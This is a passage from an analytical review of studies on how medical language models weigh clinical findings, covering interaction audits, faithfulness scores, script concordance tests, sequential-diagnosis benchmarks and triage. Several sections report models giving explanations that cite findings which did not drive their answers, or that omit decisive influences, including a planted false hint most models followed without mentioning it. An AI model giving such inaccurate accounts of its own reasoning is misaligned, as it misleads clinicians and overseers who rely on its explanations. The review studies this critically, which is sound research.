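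The mismatch may reflect how models write more than how they reason. On one measure of text similarity, MedGemma-27B's explanations were the closest to the experts' and o3's were the furthest. A model that leaves an obvious step out of a short justification loses marks even if it took that step into account. A full score also does not prove that the listed findings determined the answer, because the explanation is a self-report.

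The scores can miss agreement about which findings matter, as one published example shows. A 62-year-old man has been in hospital for a week after a stroke when he develops a fever, a cough with pus and a new shadow on his chest X-ray. The question is which microbe is most likely, and the keyed answer is *Staphylococcus aureus*. Llama-3.3-70B chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae* but got two of the three reasoning steps right, recognising a bacterial infection and a pneumonia caught in hospital. It picked out largely the same findings as the expert but was wrong about which microbe they point to.

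The expert's reasoning also has flaws. Its last step is about pneumonia that begins early in a hospital stay, usually defined as the first four days, but this patient had been there for a week. Llama also wrote that the patient's white blood cell count of 8,900 was slightly elevated, although it is well within the normal range. Llama apparently still received credit for that step because the expert had listed the same count as a sign of infection.

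## Testing which findings move a model's diagnosis

A model's written explanation can list the same findings as an expert's even if none of them affected the model's answer. In 2026, two research teams tested whether findings affected the diagnosis by hiding some of them from a model and recording how its diagnosis changed. Their conclusions seem to conflict. Liao, Deng and Ren concluded in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* that most of the findings' influence on the diagnosis was clinically plausible, while Bolla and colleagues concluded that most of the reasons models cite make no difference to their answers.

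### Margins

Liao and colleagues split each case into separate findings and gave the model a lettered list of candidate diagnoses. They recorded the log probability of every letter, not only the chosen one. If *T* is the set of findings the model can see, the margin of diagnosis *d* is its score minus that of its strongest competitor:

v_d(*T*) = s_T(*d*) − max s_T(*c*), where *c* ranges over the other diagnoses

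A positive margin means that *d* is the model's answer. At a margin of 0.7, the model assigns *d* about twice the probability it assigns the runner-up.

Suppose a model has read most of the swollen-knee case but not the sentence about the fever. The table shows invented scores before and after the model reads that sentence.

| Diagnosis | Score without fever | Score with fever | Margin without fever | Margin with fever | Change in margin |
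|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gout | −0.7 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Septic arthritis | −1.2 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.8 |
| Pseudogout | −2.0 | −2.3 | −1.3 | −1.6 | −0.3 |

The fever supports septic arthritis and counts against gout, so its relevance depends on which diagnosis the researcher is examining. Liao and colleagues therefore classify each finding by its role relative to one diagnosis. A finding can support that diagnosis, support a competing one, be the absence of something, describe background risk, or have no plausible connection. A rash is good evidence for lupus, an autoimmune disease that often affects the skin, but has no bearing on an inguinal hernia, where tissue bulges through a weak spot in the groin.

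MedPAIR's labels can't record this, because each sentence gets one label for the whole question. A model that took the fever as evidence for gout would still match a trainee who marked the fever as relevant.

Margins also show changes in confidence that leave the answer the same. If the margin of gout falls from 9 to 1, the model still answers gout, but its confidence drops from near certainty to moderate. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier tests of explanations for counting only changed answers and missing such shifts.

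### Interactions between findings

Two findings can have a different effect together than their separate effects would suggest. The interaction measures the difference:

I_d(*A*, *B*) = v_d(*A* and *B*) − v_d(*A*) − v_d(*B*) + v_d(neither)

Suppose the man with the swollen knee also has the chalky deposit on his ear, and a model's margins for gout are as follows.

| Findings shown | Margin for gout |
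|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Crystals | 4 |
| Deposit | 3 |
| Both | 4.5 |

The interaction is 4.5 − 4 − 3 + 0 = −2.5. If the two effects added up, the margin with both findings would be 7. It is 4.5 because of the redundancy that also lowers ContextCite's scores, not because the model made a mistake.

The general formula covers any set *S* of findings:

I_d(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) v_d(*T*), summed over every subset *T* of *S*

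For a single finding, it gives the change in margin from showing no findings to showing only that one. For three findings, it adds and subtracts eight margins.

The interaction between two findings can be positive for a diagnosis even when each finding counts against it. Suppose gout, septic arthritis and pseudogout start with equal scores. A fever adds 2 to the score of septic arthritis, and an X-ray showing calcium in the cartilage adds 2 to that of pseudogout. Either finding alone lowers gout's margin over its strongest competitor from 0 to −2. Both together also give −2, because the two competitors are tied and only the strongest score counts. The interaction is therefore −2 − (−2) − (−2) + 0 = +2, which could be misread as support for gout although neither finding raised its margin. The rules Liao and colleagues used would flag this interaction as suspicious.

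### Results for five small models

Most of the results come from 500 cases in *DDXPlus* (2022), a dataset of about 1.3 million synthetic patients covering 49 conditions, generated from a medical knowledge base and a commercial diagnosis system. Liao and colleagues varied eight findings per case, which gives 256 combinations, and calculated interactions among up to three findings. They also used 400 cases from two collections of case reports, varying six findings per case. The five models, which anyone can download, have only 4 to 8 billion parameters.

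Automatic rules then sorted the strong interactions by their sign and the roles of the findings. The table shows each group's share of total interaction strength on DDXPlus. Strength is the size of an interaction, regardless of sign.

| Group | Share of strength |
|---|---|
| Conflict between competing diagnoses | 42.7% |
| Support for the correct diagnosis | 36.6% |
| Background and history | 7.9% |
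| Weak or ambiguous | 5.3% |
| Redundancy | 4.4% |
| Misuse of absent findings | 2.2% |

Liao and colleagues report that plausible support and conflict make up 86.6% to 89.6% of the strength, depending on the model. Those figures also include the weak and redundant interactions. Without those interactions, the average is 79.3%.

Either figure is weak evidence of good judgement, because the rules count few outcomes as failures. A positive interaction between findings that support the correct diagnosis counts as support, and a negative one counts as redundancy, which the broader figures include under conflict. A model whose margins moved at random might therefore also get a high share. BioMistral-7B diagnosed only 54.6% of the DDXPlus cases correctly and OpenBioLLM-8B 74.0%, yet their shares were 87.3% and 86.6%. Applying the same rules to random margins would show how much of the result comes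 from the rules.

Interactions among three findings contributed 54.4% of the strength, and they are the most sensitive to quirks in how a model reacts to a particular prompt. If such quirks moved each margin by about 1, independently of the others, combining eight margins would produce interactions with an average size of about 2.3, close to the observed average of 2.16.

### What the reviewers accepted

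The clinical review is better evidence. Five medically trained reviewers with PhDs judged 130 strong interactions from DDXPlus without knowing which model or group each came from. They all gave the same verdict on 77% of the interactions before discussing their disagreements.

| Group | Valid | Questionable | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the correct diagnosis | 29 | 1 | 0 |
| Conflict between diagnoses | 36 | 4 | 0 |
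| Background and history | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Misuse of absent findings | 9 | 0 | 11 |
| Control or unclear | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 111 | 8 | 11 |

All 11 invalid interactions came from the group the rules had flagged for misuse of absent findings. In some, the lack of recent travel seemed to support allergic sinusitis, an asthma attack or Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. In others, details about a rash or the absence of peeling skin seemed to support an inguinal hernia or influenza.

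Some of these verdicts may be too harsh. Not having travelled makes certain infections less likely, so it could reasonably raise asthma's margin if one of those infections is its closest competitor. The reviewers also saw the sign of each interaction, and a positive sign does not mean that the finding raised the margin.

Another result in the same study casts doubt on how well the rules locate the errors. Liao and colleagues also checked a random sample of 100 strong interactions that the rules had not flagged as suspicious, and 10% were invalid. But the main review found no invalid interactions among the 110 from the other groups. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of that would be about 1 in 100,000. The researchers do not explain the conflict. The flagged group contains only 2.5% of strong interactions, so if the 10% figure is right, most of the invalid ones are outside it.

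The way researchers hide a finding can also create suspicious interactions. When Liao and colleagues marked hidden findings as "not specified" instead of deleting them, the number of suspicious interactions per case fell from 1.38 to 0.15 for BioMistral. For Qwen2.5-7B it fell only from 2.38 to 2.17, so deletion does not explain most of that model's suspicious interactions.

Testing one finding at a time caught none of the 11 invalid interactions, and testing pairs as well caught four. This is weaker evidence for testing combinations than it seems, because the 11 came from a list of 300 flagged interactions that included some among three findings. Only six of the 300 involved a single finding, so a random draw of 11 would include none of those six about 80% of the time.

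### Removing a relative's diagnosis

Liao and colleagues removed findings from otherwise complete cases to see whether a suspicious interaction affected the final diagnosis. One patient had myasthenia gravis, an autoimmune disease that weakens the muscles, and the text mentioned a family history of it. Removing that phrase lowered the margin of myasthenia gravis by 9.50 for Qwen and 6.13 for BioMistral, which reduced its odds against the closest competing diagnosis by factors of about 13,000 and 460.

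A family history makes the disease more likely, but most patients have no affected relative, and few doctors would give it that much weight. The disease's name also appeared among the options, and this match in wording may have added to the effect, as it did with Hong and colleagues' distractors.

Qwen still answered myasthenia gravis without the family history phrase, while BioMistral changed its answer. A test that counts only changed answers would show no effect on Qwen, although the phrase had the larger effect on Qwen's margin. The spurious rate also misses effects that don't change the answer.

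The effect of removing skin findings depended on the disease. In one case, the margin of lupus fell by 7.50, as it should, because skin findings are good evidence for lupus. The margin of inguinal hernia rose by 2.25, so the skin findings had been supporting a competing diagnosis. The model had not treated a rash as a sign of a hernia, even though skin findings appeared in positive interactions for hernia.

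A larger test, with 86 cases, supports this more cautious reading. Where the models had first answered correctly, editing the skin findings strongly changed the result in 29.3% of the hernia tests with strong skin interactions and in 27.8% of the tests in a comparison group with weak ones, although that group had only five cases. A strong interaction was therefore a poor predictor of whether the finding affected the complete case.

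### Removing the concepts a model cites

Bolla and colleagues started from the models' explanations instead. They asked six models to answer 150 MedQA questions and name the key clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again. The Causal Faithfulness Score is the share of removals that changed the answer:

CFS = (cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) / (all cited concepts)

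Suppose a model justified a diagnosis of gout with five findings: the crystals, the sudden onset, the man's age, the beer and the sterile cultures. If only removing the crystals changed its answer, the score would be 1/5, or 0.20. The published average is 0.233, although the figures for the six models average 0.25.

Some answers would have changed even if no finding had been removed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), a companion study with the same six models, gives the temperature as 0.7, which is high enough for answers to vary between runs. Bolla and colleagues asked every original question ten times and also tested reworded versions. If *a* is the average share of runs that gave the most common answer, two runs should disagree between 1 − *a* and 1 − *a*² of the time. The table uses this range to estimate how often asking the same question again would change the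 answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Changed by asking again (estimate) | Changed by rewording | Changed by removing a cited concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 8–15% | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 72% | 17–31% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 82% | 8–15% | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 83% | 9–17% | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 4–8% | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 27–47% | 51% | 28% |

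For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, removing a supposedly important concept changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did, so these models' scores may be mostly random variation. For the other three models, removal changed the answer clearly more often than rewording did, by 9 to 19 percentage points.

Purkayastha and colleagues also found that adding a sex and an ethnic group to the start of a question changed 20.3% of answers, which is close to the effect of removing a cited concept. But the additions sometimes made the question incoherent. One version began with a 45-year-old white man who "presents with a 25-year-old woman".

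Some of the cited concepts also seem to be missing from the questions. In the paper's worked example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o mini correctly chose low parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. It cited five concepts, and the researchers counted three as having caused the answer: the heart defect, DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid gland. The last two don't appear in the case as printed. Removing a term that isn't there leaves the text unchanged, so any change in the model's answer would have to come from random variation, unless the researchers also altered the answer options.

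### The correctness paradox

The average score was 0.212 when the model's answer was correct and 0.398 when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues call this the correctness paradox and suggest that models often reach right answers through shortcuts, then add plausible clinical reasons. But the same pattern could appear without any bad reasoning.

Easy questions probably contain more redundant evidence, so even a good doctor could score 0 on a classic case of gout. Bolla and colleagues classified questions as easy, medium or hard by how many of the models answered them correctly. MiniMax scored 0.035 on the easy questions and 0.382 on the hard ones. Since most right answers come from easy questions, comparing right and wrong answers largely means comparing easy and hard questions. Comparing right and wrong answers at the same level of difficulty would help separate the effects of correctness and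 difficulty, but the researchers do not report this comparison.

Wrong answers are also more likely to be unstable. A model might answer 70 of 100 questions correctly every time and pick at random between the right option and a wrong one on the other 30. It would get about 85 right and 15 wrong. If we removed a concept that has no effect and asked again, those 70 answers would stay the same and about half of the other 30 would change. That is about 9% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. MiniMax, which got 85% of the questions right in this comparison, had scores of 0.09 for right answers and 0.41 for wrong ones.

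Chance explains less of DeepSeek's result. It scored 0.30 even on its right answers, well above the 8% to 15% expected from asking again.

Concepts missing from the vignette could widen the gap further. A model that recognises DiGeorge syndrome may cite the syndrome itself, which exam writers usually leave out of the case, while a model that doesn't recognise it may just repeat findings from the text. Only the second model's concepts can be removed from the vignette, so the first model would get a lower score even though its answer is correct and stable. It is unclear how often this happened.

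In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) compared a similar score with human judgements of whether a model's reasoning was faithful. Their score measures how much the probability of the final answer changes when someone removes a step from the written reasoning. Human annotators had judged 1,303 responses to questions in logic, mathematics, general knowledge and biology, and the average scores cover about half of them.

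| Human judgement | Responses | Average removal score |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, faithful reasoning | 682 | 0.230 |
| Right answer, unfaithful reasoning | 107 | 0.405 |
| Wrong answer, faithful reasoning | 281 | 0.371 |
| Wrong answer, unfaithful reasoning | 233 | 0.397 |

The responses that people considered correct and faithful had the lowest scores. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing. The annotators judged the reasoning unfaithful in 14% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, the opposite of what the correctness paradox implies. However, they may have known which answers were right, which could have influenced their judgments. Deleting a reasoning step is also not the same as deleting a symptom.

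In earlier work, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) found that one such score, a measure of how much models depend on their written reasoning, correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74). They doubted that this score was a valid measure of faithfulness.

Stronger models also change their wrong answers more readily than their right ones. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* required each reason a model gave to include an exact quote from the question, which avoids the problem of missing concepts. The published figures imply that hiding one quote turned roughly 5% of ChatGPT-5's right answers wrong and a third of its wrong answers right. ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers, so the second rate is very uncertain.

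These rates also help explain the claim, repeated in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, that hiding reasons helped about as often as it hurt. The rate of helping is a share of the few wrong answers, while the rate of hurting is a share of the many right ones. Hiding reasons hurt slightly more often than it helped, since overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points.

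### Agreement between models

Bolla and colleagues compared the models in pairs and found that paired models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. The researchers take this as a sign that models can reach the same answer for different reasons, so agreement between them is weak confirmation.

But two runs of the same model shared only about 7% of their concepts on average. Different models therefore overlapped about as much as two runs of the same model. MiniMax and MedGemma shared 9.3% of their concepts, compared with 6% between MiniMax's runs and 7% between MedGemma's. Differences in wording and chance variation in which five concepts a model lists probably lower both kinds of overlap.

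The low overlap isn't good evidence for the advice not to rely on agreement. The advice may still be sound, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

### Influences that explanations leave out

In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) distinguish unsound explanations, which cite something that had no influence on the answer, from incomplete ones, which omit something that did. The Causal Faithfulness Score tests only for unsound explanations. If a model diagnosed gout because of the beer but cited only the crystals, the score would not test the beer's influence.

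Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested for both faults. They removed each concept from 30 MedQA vignettes, whether or not the model had cited it, and collected 50 responses to each version, which reduces the effect of random variation. The correlation between a concept's influence on the answers and how often the explanations mentioned it was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These older models' explanations were therefore somewhat informative, but the uncertainty is too large to rank the models.

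In one vignette, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure and a slow pulse, refuses food and insists she is fat. Claude had to identify the best long-term treatment. Her mental state on arrival influenced its answers more than any other concept, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It always mentioned her vital signs, which had about a fifth of the influence. A doctor might reasonably use her mental state to choose between outpatient therapy and a psychiatric ward, so the omission does not mean Claude's decision was bad.

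A model's explanation can also omit a decisive influence on its answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* tested this by adding a false hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations for those answers, and the other two almost never did. The hint was a direct statement from the user, which is a much stronger influence than a stray detail in a vignette.

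Luo and colleagues propose removing every detail the model did not give as a reason in its first explanation, then asking the model again. This made explanations more faithful on questions with planted hints and on questions about social stereotypes. In medicine it could be risky, because a model may not mention a normal test result that ruled out a dangerous disease.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

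The audit by Liao and colleagues and the Causal Faithfulness Score from Bolla and colleagues could give opposite impressions of the same behaviour. In the example with the crystals and the chalky deposit, the audit would record effects of 4 and 3 and an interaction of −2.5, all of which its rules allow. The Causal Faithfulness Score would be 0 out of 2, because the model still answers gout when either finding is missing, with a margin of 3 or more. The audit includes a finding's effect when the model has little other information, whereas the score is based on removing the finding from an otherwise complete case.

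The audit's headline figure is probably too favourable, because its rules accept most patterns. Redundant evidence lowers the score of 0.233, and random variation raises it. The reviewers' verdicts are more informative than either figure. The reviewers accepted 111 of 130 interactions, even though the sample deliberately included many suspicious ones. But they were judging small models on synthetic cases, and the conflicting 10% error rate in the random sample remains unexplained.

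Both teams tested OpenBioLLM-8B. It had the best average accuracy of the five models in the audit, but the worst of the six in the other study, where rewording questions changed half of its answers. Part of the difference arises because Liao and colleagues read the probabilities of the option letters directly, which avoids the random variation of written answers.

Replacing a finding, as with the crystals of pseudogout, can be more informative than deleting it. Purkayastha and colleagues had each of the six models make such a change itself, altering a case slightly so that a chosen wrong option became correct, and then answer the new version. Only 25.3% of the attempts succeeded, according to automatic checks that no clinician reviewed.

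In one successful attempt, doubling the patient's weight doubled the correct dose of heparin, a blood thinner. In a failed attempt, GPT-4o mini only changed the patient from a man to a woman, which did not affect the answer. The target answer was the first other option in the list, so some tasks may have been impossible to complete with a small change. MedGemma succeeded 63.3% of the time, while DeepSeek, which had the highest Causal Faithfulness Score, succeeded only 10.0%.

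## Weighing findings that arrive one at a time

A complete vignette leaves out part of the work of judging relevance. When the man with the swollen knee reaches the emergency department, nobody has drawn fluid from the joint yet, so nobody knows about the crystals. His doctor has to decide how much each new finding should change the diagnosis, what to check next, and when there is enough evidence to act. An exam question supplies all the findings at once, so a model answering it doesn't have to make these decisions.

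### Script concordance tests

Medical schools test part of this skill with script concordance tests. The candidate reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, then learns one new finding and rates how it changes the likelihood of that diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). The rating therefore shows whether the finding is relevant to that one diagnosis, in which direction, and how strongly.

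No single answer is correct. A panel of experienced clinicians rates the same item, and the candidate gets partial credit for agreeing with some of them. Warner and colleagues include a public set of these items in their collection of benchmarks. The usual scoring rule is:

credit = (panellists who chose this answer) / (panellists who chose the most popular answer)

Suppose the doctor suspects septic arthritis, and the Gram stain then shows no bacteria. The stain misses many joint infections, so a negative result is weaker evidence against septic arthritis than it seems. The panel's ratings below are invented.

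| Septic arthritis becomes | Panellists | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Much less likely (−2) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Less likely (−1) | 5 | 1.0 |
| No more or less likely (0) | 4 | 0.8 |
| More likely (+1) | 0 | 0 |
| Much more likely (+2) | 0 | 0 |

A model that treats the stain as decisive scores 0.2, while one that ignores it scores 0.8. The panellists would average 0.84 on this item, so even experts should not expect a perfect score.

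The rule works best with a large panel. *ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark of emergency cases, used only three physicians for its items. If three panellists choose three different answers, each answer gets full credit under the usual rule.

McCoy and colleagues (2025) collected 750 questions from ten datasets and compared language models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, who have finished their training. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The study's preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, also reports 58.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models matched or beat the students on several tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

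Human scores depend on the test. In one example, *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) reported averages of 51.6 for students, 71.2 for residents and 76.7 for specialists. They dropped 20 of the 90 questions after the test, which may have widened these gaps if they kept the questions that best separated the groups.

The models in McCoy and colleagues' study, especially those trained to reason before answering, chose extreme ratings too often. The models also often failed to recognise that a finding should change nothing. ICT&health's *Study* reports McCoy's conclusion that advanced models overestimate the relevance of trivial details. McCoy's study provides more direct evidence than MedPAIR because practising physicians rated the same findings as the models.

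However, the ratings are self-reported relevance, and a model may use the scale differently from the panel. If it picks +2 whenever a diagnosis becomes clearly more likely, it will lose marks even if it ranks the findings in the same order as the panel. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use the scale better.

### Deciding when there is enough evidence

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, tested when models commit to a diagnosis. Their benchmark, MedEVM, splits 1,050 published case reports into single findings, about 26 per case. The model sees ten possible diagnoses and receives one finding at a time. After each finding, it either waits or gives an answer, which ends the case. The instructions are to answer as soon as the findings rule out the other nine diagnoses.

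Each case has a sufficiency point, the first finding after which only the correct diagnosis remains possible, which comes on average at about the 21st finding. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol set these points independently, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds then checked 200 cases, and the majority accepted 94% of them.

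MedEVM therefore does not compare models with physicians. Its standard is also stricter than medical practice, because doctors who suspect septic arthritis usually start antibiotics before culture results have ruled anything out.

All nine models in the main experiment answered too early in some cases, ranging from 15.8% of cases for Kimi K2.5 to 99.1% for Qwen3-8B. Seven of them were also tested with reasoning switched on, and in that setting they nearly always answered early. The table shows four of the seven, with accuracy as a share of the answers given.

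| Model | Early answers | Accuracy | Early answers, reasoning on | Accuracy, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 10.9% | 99.7% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 59.2% | 99.6% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 72.9% | 94.1% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 70.5% | 97.3% | 28.5% |

A blind guess among ten diagnoses would be right 10% of the time, so the two Qwen3 models must often have answered when they knew little more than the patient's age and sex. This is surprising, because reasoning made Qwen3-8B more accurate on complete vignettes, with and without distractors. The prompt or the required answer format may have led the models to answer at once.

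Other models waited too long. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the two Kimi models left about a third of the cases unanswered. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 left 59.8% unanswered and so scored only 34.2%, although about 85% of the answers it gave were right. These rates seem to depend heavily on the set-up, since Kimi K2.6 answered early in 17.0% of cases in the main experiment and 49.6% in the later comparison.

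Lack of medical knowledge does not explain most of the delays. Among cases that reached the sufficiency point, the models gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86%. When the researchers blocked early answers, accuracy on the affected cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 points, but some gain was almost inevitable because the models saw more of each case before answering.

### Reordered and misleading findings

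Feng and colleagues also shuffled the findings that came before the sufficiency point. This changed between 29.0% and 52.9% of outcomes, depending on the model. These figures include cases where the model answered in one order but not the other.

Most of these changes probably occurred because the models stopped early. If a model answers after five findings, shuffling the case gives it a different five. When both versions reached the sufficiency point, so that the model had read the same findings, only 6.2% to 20.6% of outcomes differed. That range excludes Qwen3-8B, which reached that point in only seven cases. Changing only the letters of the answer options altered 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes, so the remaining effect of order is hard to distinguish from general instability.

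In another experiment, the researchers took 318 cases and added to each a finding that favoured a wrong diagnosis. One patient had a fungus ball in the middle ear, and the added finding was a flat result on a test of eardrum movement, which suggests fluid behind the eardrum. Each finding had a weak and a strong version. When placed early in the case, the strong version lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than the weak one.

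Unlike the jokes and pets that other researchers added to complete vignettes, these findings are real evidence. A good clinician might also lean towards fluid for a while, then change the diagnosis when the laboratory found fungus. The models often did not fully adjust. Once all the original findings had arrived, they still gave the wrong diagnosis a probability 4.4 to 12.5 points higher after the strong version than after the weak one. When the strong version came after the sufficiency point, it also made models 3.9 to 17.9 points less likely to rank the correct diagnosis first. That result is harder to justify, because the earlier findings had already ruled out the wrong diagnosis.

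Feng and colleagues reduced these problems by adding a checking step. The model looks up findings that distinguish similar diseases, and a separate run of the same model reviews each proposed diagnosis and supports it with exact quotations from the case. Across five models, accuracy rose by 12.0 to 51.1 points, and the share of outcomes that changed after reordering fell from 28.5–44.5% to 0.9–4.5%. Accuracy rose most for Claude Opus 4.8, which had previously left most cases unanswered.

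### Removing the strongest clues

In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) studied missing information by removing clues from 40 rare cases. Clinicians ranked the clues by importance, and the researchers then made five versions of each case. They tested GPT-4o mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical model. The first and last rows of the table show published accuracies, and the other three were calculated from the published failure rates.

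| Version of the case | GPT-4o mini | HuatuoGPT-o1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 95.0% | 77.5% |
| Name of the diagnosis removed | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Strongest clue also removed | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Two strongest clues removed | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Most major clues removed or made vague | 32.5% | 22.5% |

The full report could still name the diagnosis, so the fall in accuracy from 95.0% to 32.5% exaggerates the effect of missing clues. Removing the name alone accounts for nearly half of the fall. Removing the strongest clue then made GPT-4o mini miss only one more case, but also removing the second strongest made it miss another 13, so the two clues may often have been redundant.

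The results are partly reassuring because the clues that clinicians considered most important also had a large effect on the models' answers, as they should if the models use evidence well. Removing the same number of unimportant details would show whether the effect is specific to those clues. No clinicians tried to diagnose the shortened cases, so 32.5% may be a reasonable score without the most important clues.

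The models' explanations are more of a concern. Two physicians and two senior medical interns rated the answers from 0 to 1. On the version with the fewest clues, diagnostic precision fell to 0.453, but GPT-4o mini still scored 0.881 for communication. A reader could not have told from the quality of the writing that the vignette contained too little evidence.

### Asking for the right findings

Clinicians also have to find the evidence. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, tested GPT-5.5 on 181 cases that it could diagnose from the full text. When it had to request information one item at a time, it was right in 33.1% of cases after three requests. Ling then showed it the whole case, without the answer, and had it pick the most useful facts. A fresh run of the model given three of these facts was right in 73.5% of cases.

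GPT-5.5 sometimes repeated earlier requests or asked for information the case did not contain, so three requests produced only 2.09 new facts on average. With the same number of facts chosen in hindsight, accuracy was 63.0%, so most of the gap came from which facts the model obtained. In 64.6% of cases, six requests did not uncover the fact the model later ranked as most useful. In a separate test on 100 cases, replacing the facts helped much more than putting the same facts in a better order.

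Hindsight is a demanding standard, however, because a doctor who orders five tests does not know which one will be abnormal, whereas a model that has read the whole case does. The selection may also reveal the model's diagnosis, as the trainees' labels may have done in MedPAIR. Physicians did not do the same task, so it is unclear how much of the 40-point gap reflects poor judgement.

### Relying on the chief complaint

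In triage, emergency departments sort arriving patients by urgency. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six models conversations between a nurse and a patient. The models assigned one of five urgency levels after the first four utterances, which contain the chief complaint (the main reason for the visit), and again at four later points.

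On complete hospital records, the models' agreement with the correct level was 0.59 to 0.70 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts an error of two levels four times as much as an error of one. They did worse on the conversations, and reading more of a conversation helped little or not at all. In the four open-weight models, the probability of the correct level even fell as the conversation went on.

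Deleting the first four utterances changed the models' agreement scores by 0.02 to 0.21 at the first checkpoint, and the effect persisted. Deleting later parts of the conversation made almost no difference. Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring, which usually means giving too much weight to whatever comes first. But when they moved the chief complaint to the end, agreement returned to its original level once the models had read it. The models seem to rely more on what the complaint says than on where it appears.

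Three emergency clinicians also assessed 50 of the conversations. Both they and the models could choose when to commit to an urgency level.

| | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.295 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.280 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.215 |

The clinicians tended to wait longer than the models. This is strong evidence of a difference, because both did the same task with the same information. But language models had written these 50 conversations from records with known urgency levels, and the clinicians' near-perfect scores suggest that the cases were clearer than many real ones. The tested models also had their reasoning switched off, although switching it on did not help most of them in the main experiment.

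Models can still do well with little information. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports a study in *Science* of 76 real emergency cases. At triage, when the least information was available, OpenAI's o1 gave the right or nearly right diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for two attending physicians. The model worked from written records, so hospital staff had already chosen which details to record.

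Results also depend on whether researchers score one diagnosis or the whole list of possibilities. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study of 21 models that usually reached the right final diagnosis but produced inadequate lists of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time.

### Updating a risk estimate

Another study found that a model can ignore uninformative updates and respond more strongly to stronger evidence. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) used records from 2,000 intensive care patients. The main model, Qwen3-8B, estimated the risk that a patient would need a breathing tube and ventilator within 24 hours. Zeng and Zhang then gave it its previous estimate and invented new measurements of breathing rate, oxygen saturation and oxygen supply. The table shows the average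 change in estimated risk, in percentage points.

| Size of the change in measurements | Patient worse | Patient better |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 | −11.7 |
| Moderate | +30.9 | −18.7 |
| Strong | +45.2 | −25.6 |

Telling the model that no new measurements were available did not change its estimate. Repeating the old values changed the estimate by an average of 0.74 points, with no change in 97.0% of cases.

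Feng and colleagues found the same model much less stable. They compared its responses after a repeated finding with those after an irrelevant remark, such as "The weather is sunny today." Neither addition gave new information about the patient, but the responses differed in 34.4% of comparisons. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast. In Zeng and Zhang's study, the model could see its previous estimate and was allowed to keep it, so it could stay consistent by copying a number. Feng and colleagues had it choose again between waiting and ten diagnoses.

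Qwen3-8B also reacted more strongly to worsening than to improvement. This is partly because a risk of 30% can rise by 70 percentage points but fall by only 30. After the researchers adjusted for this, the model reacted slightly more to improvement when changes were subtle, but still more to worsening when they were moderate or strong.

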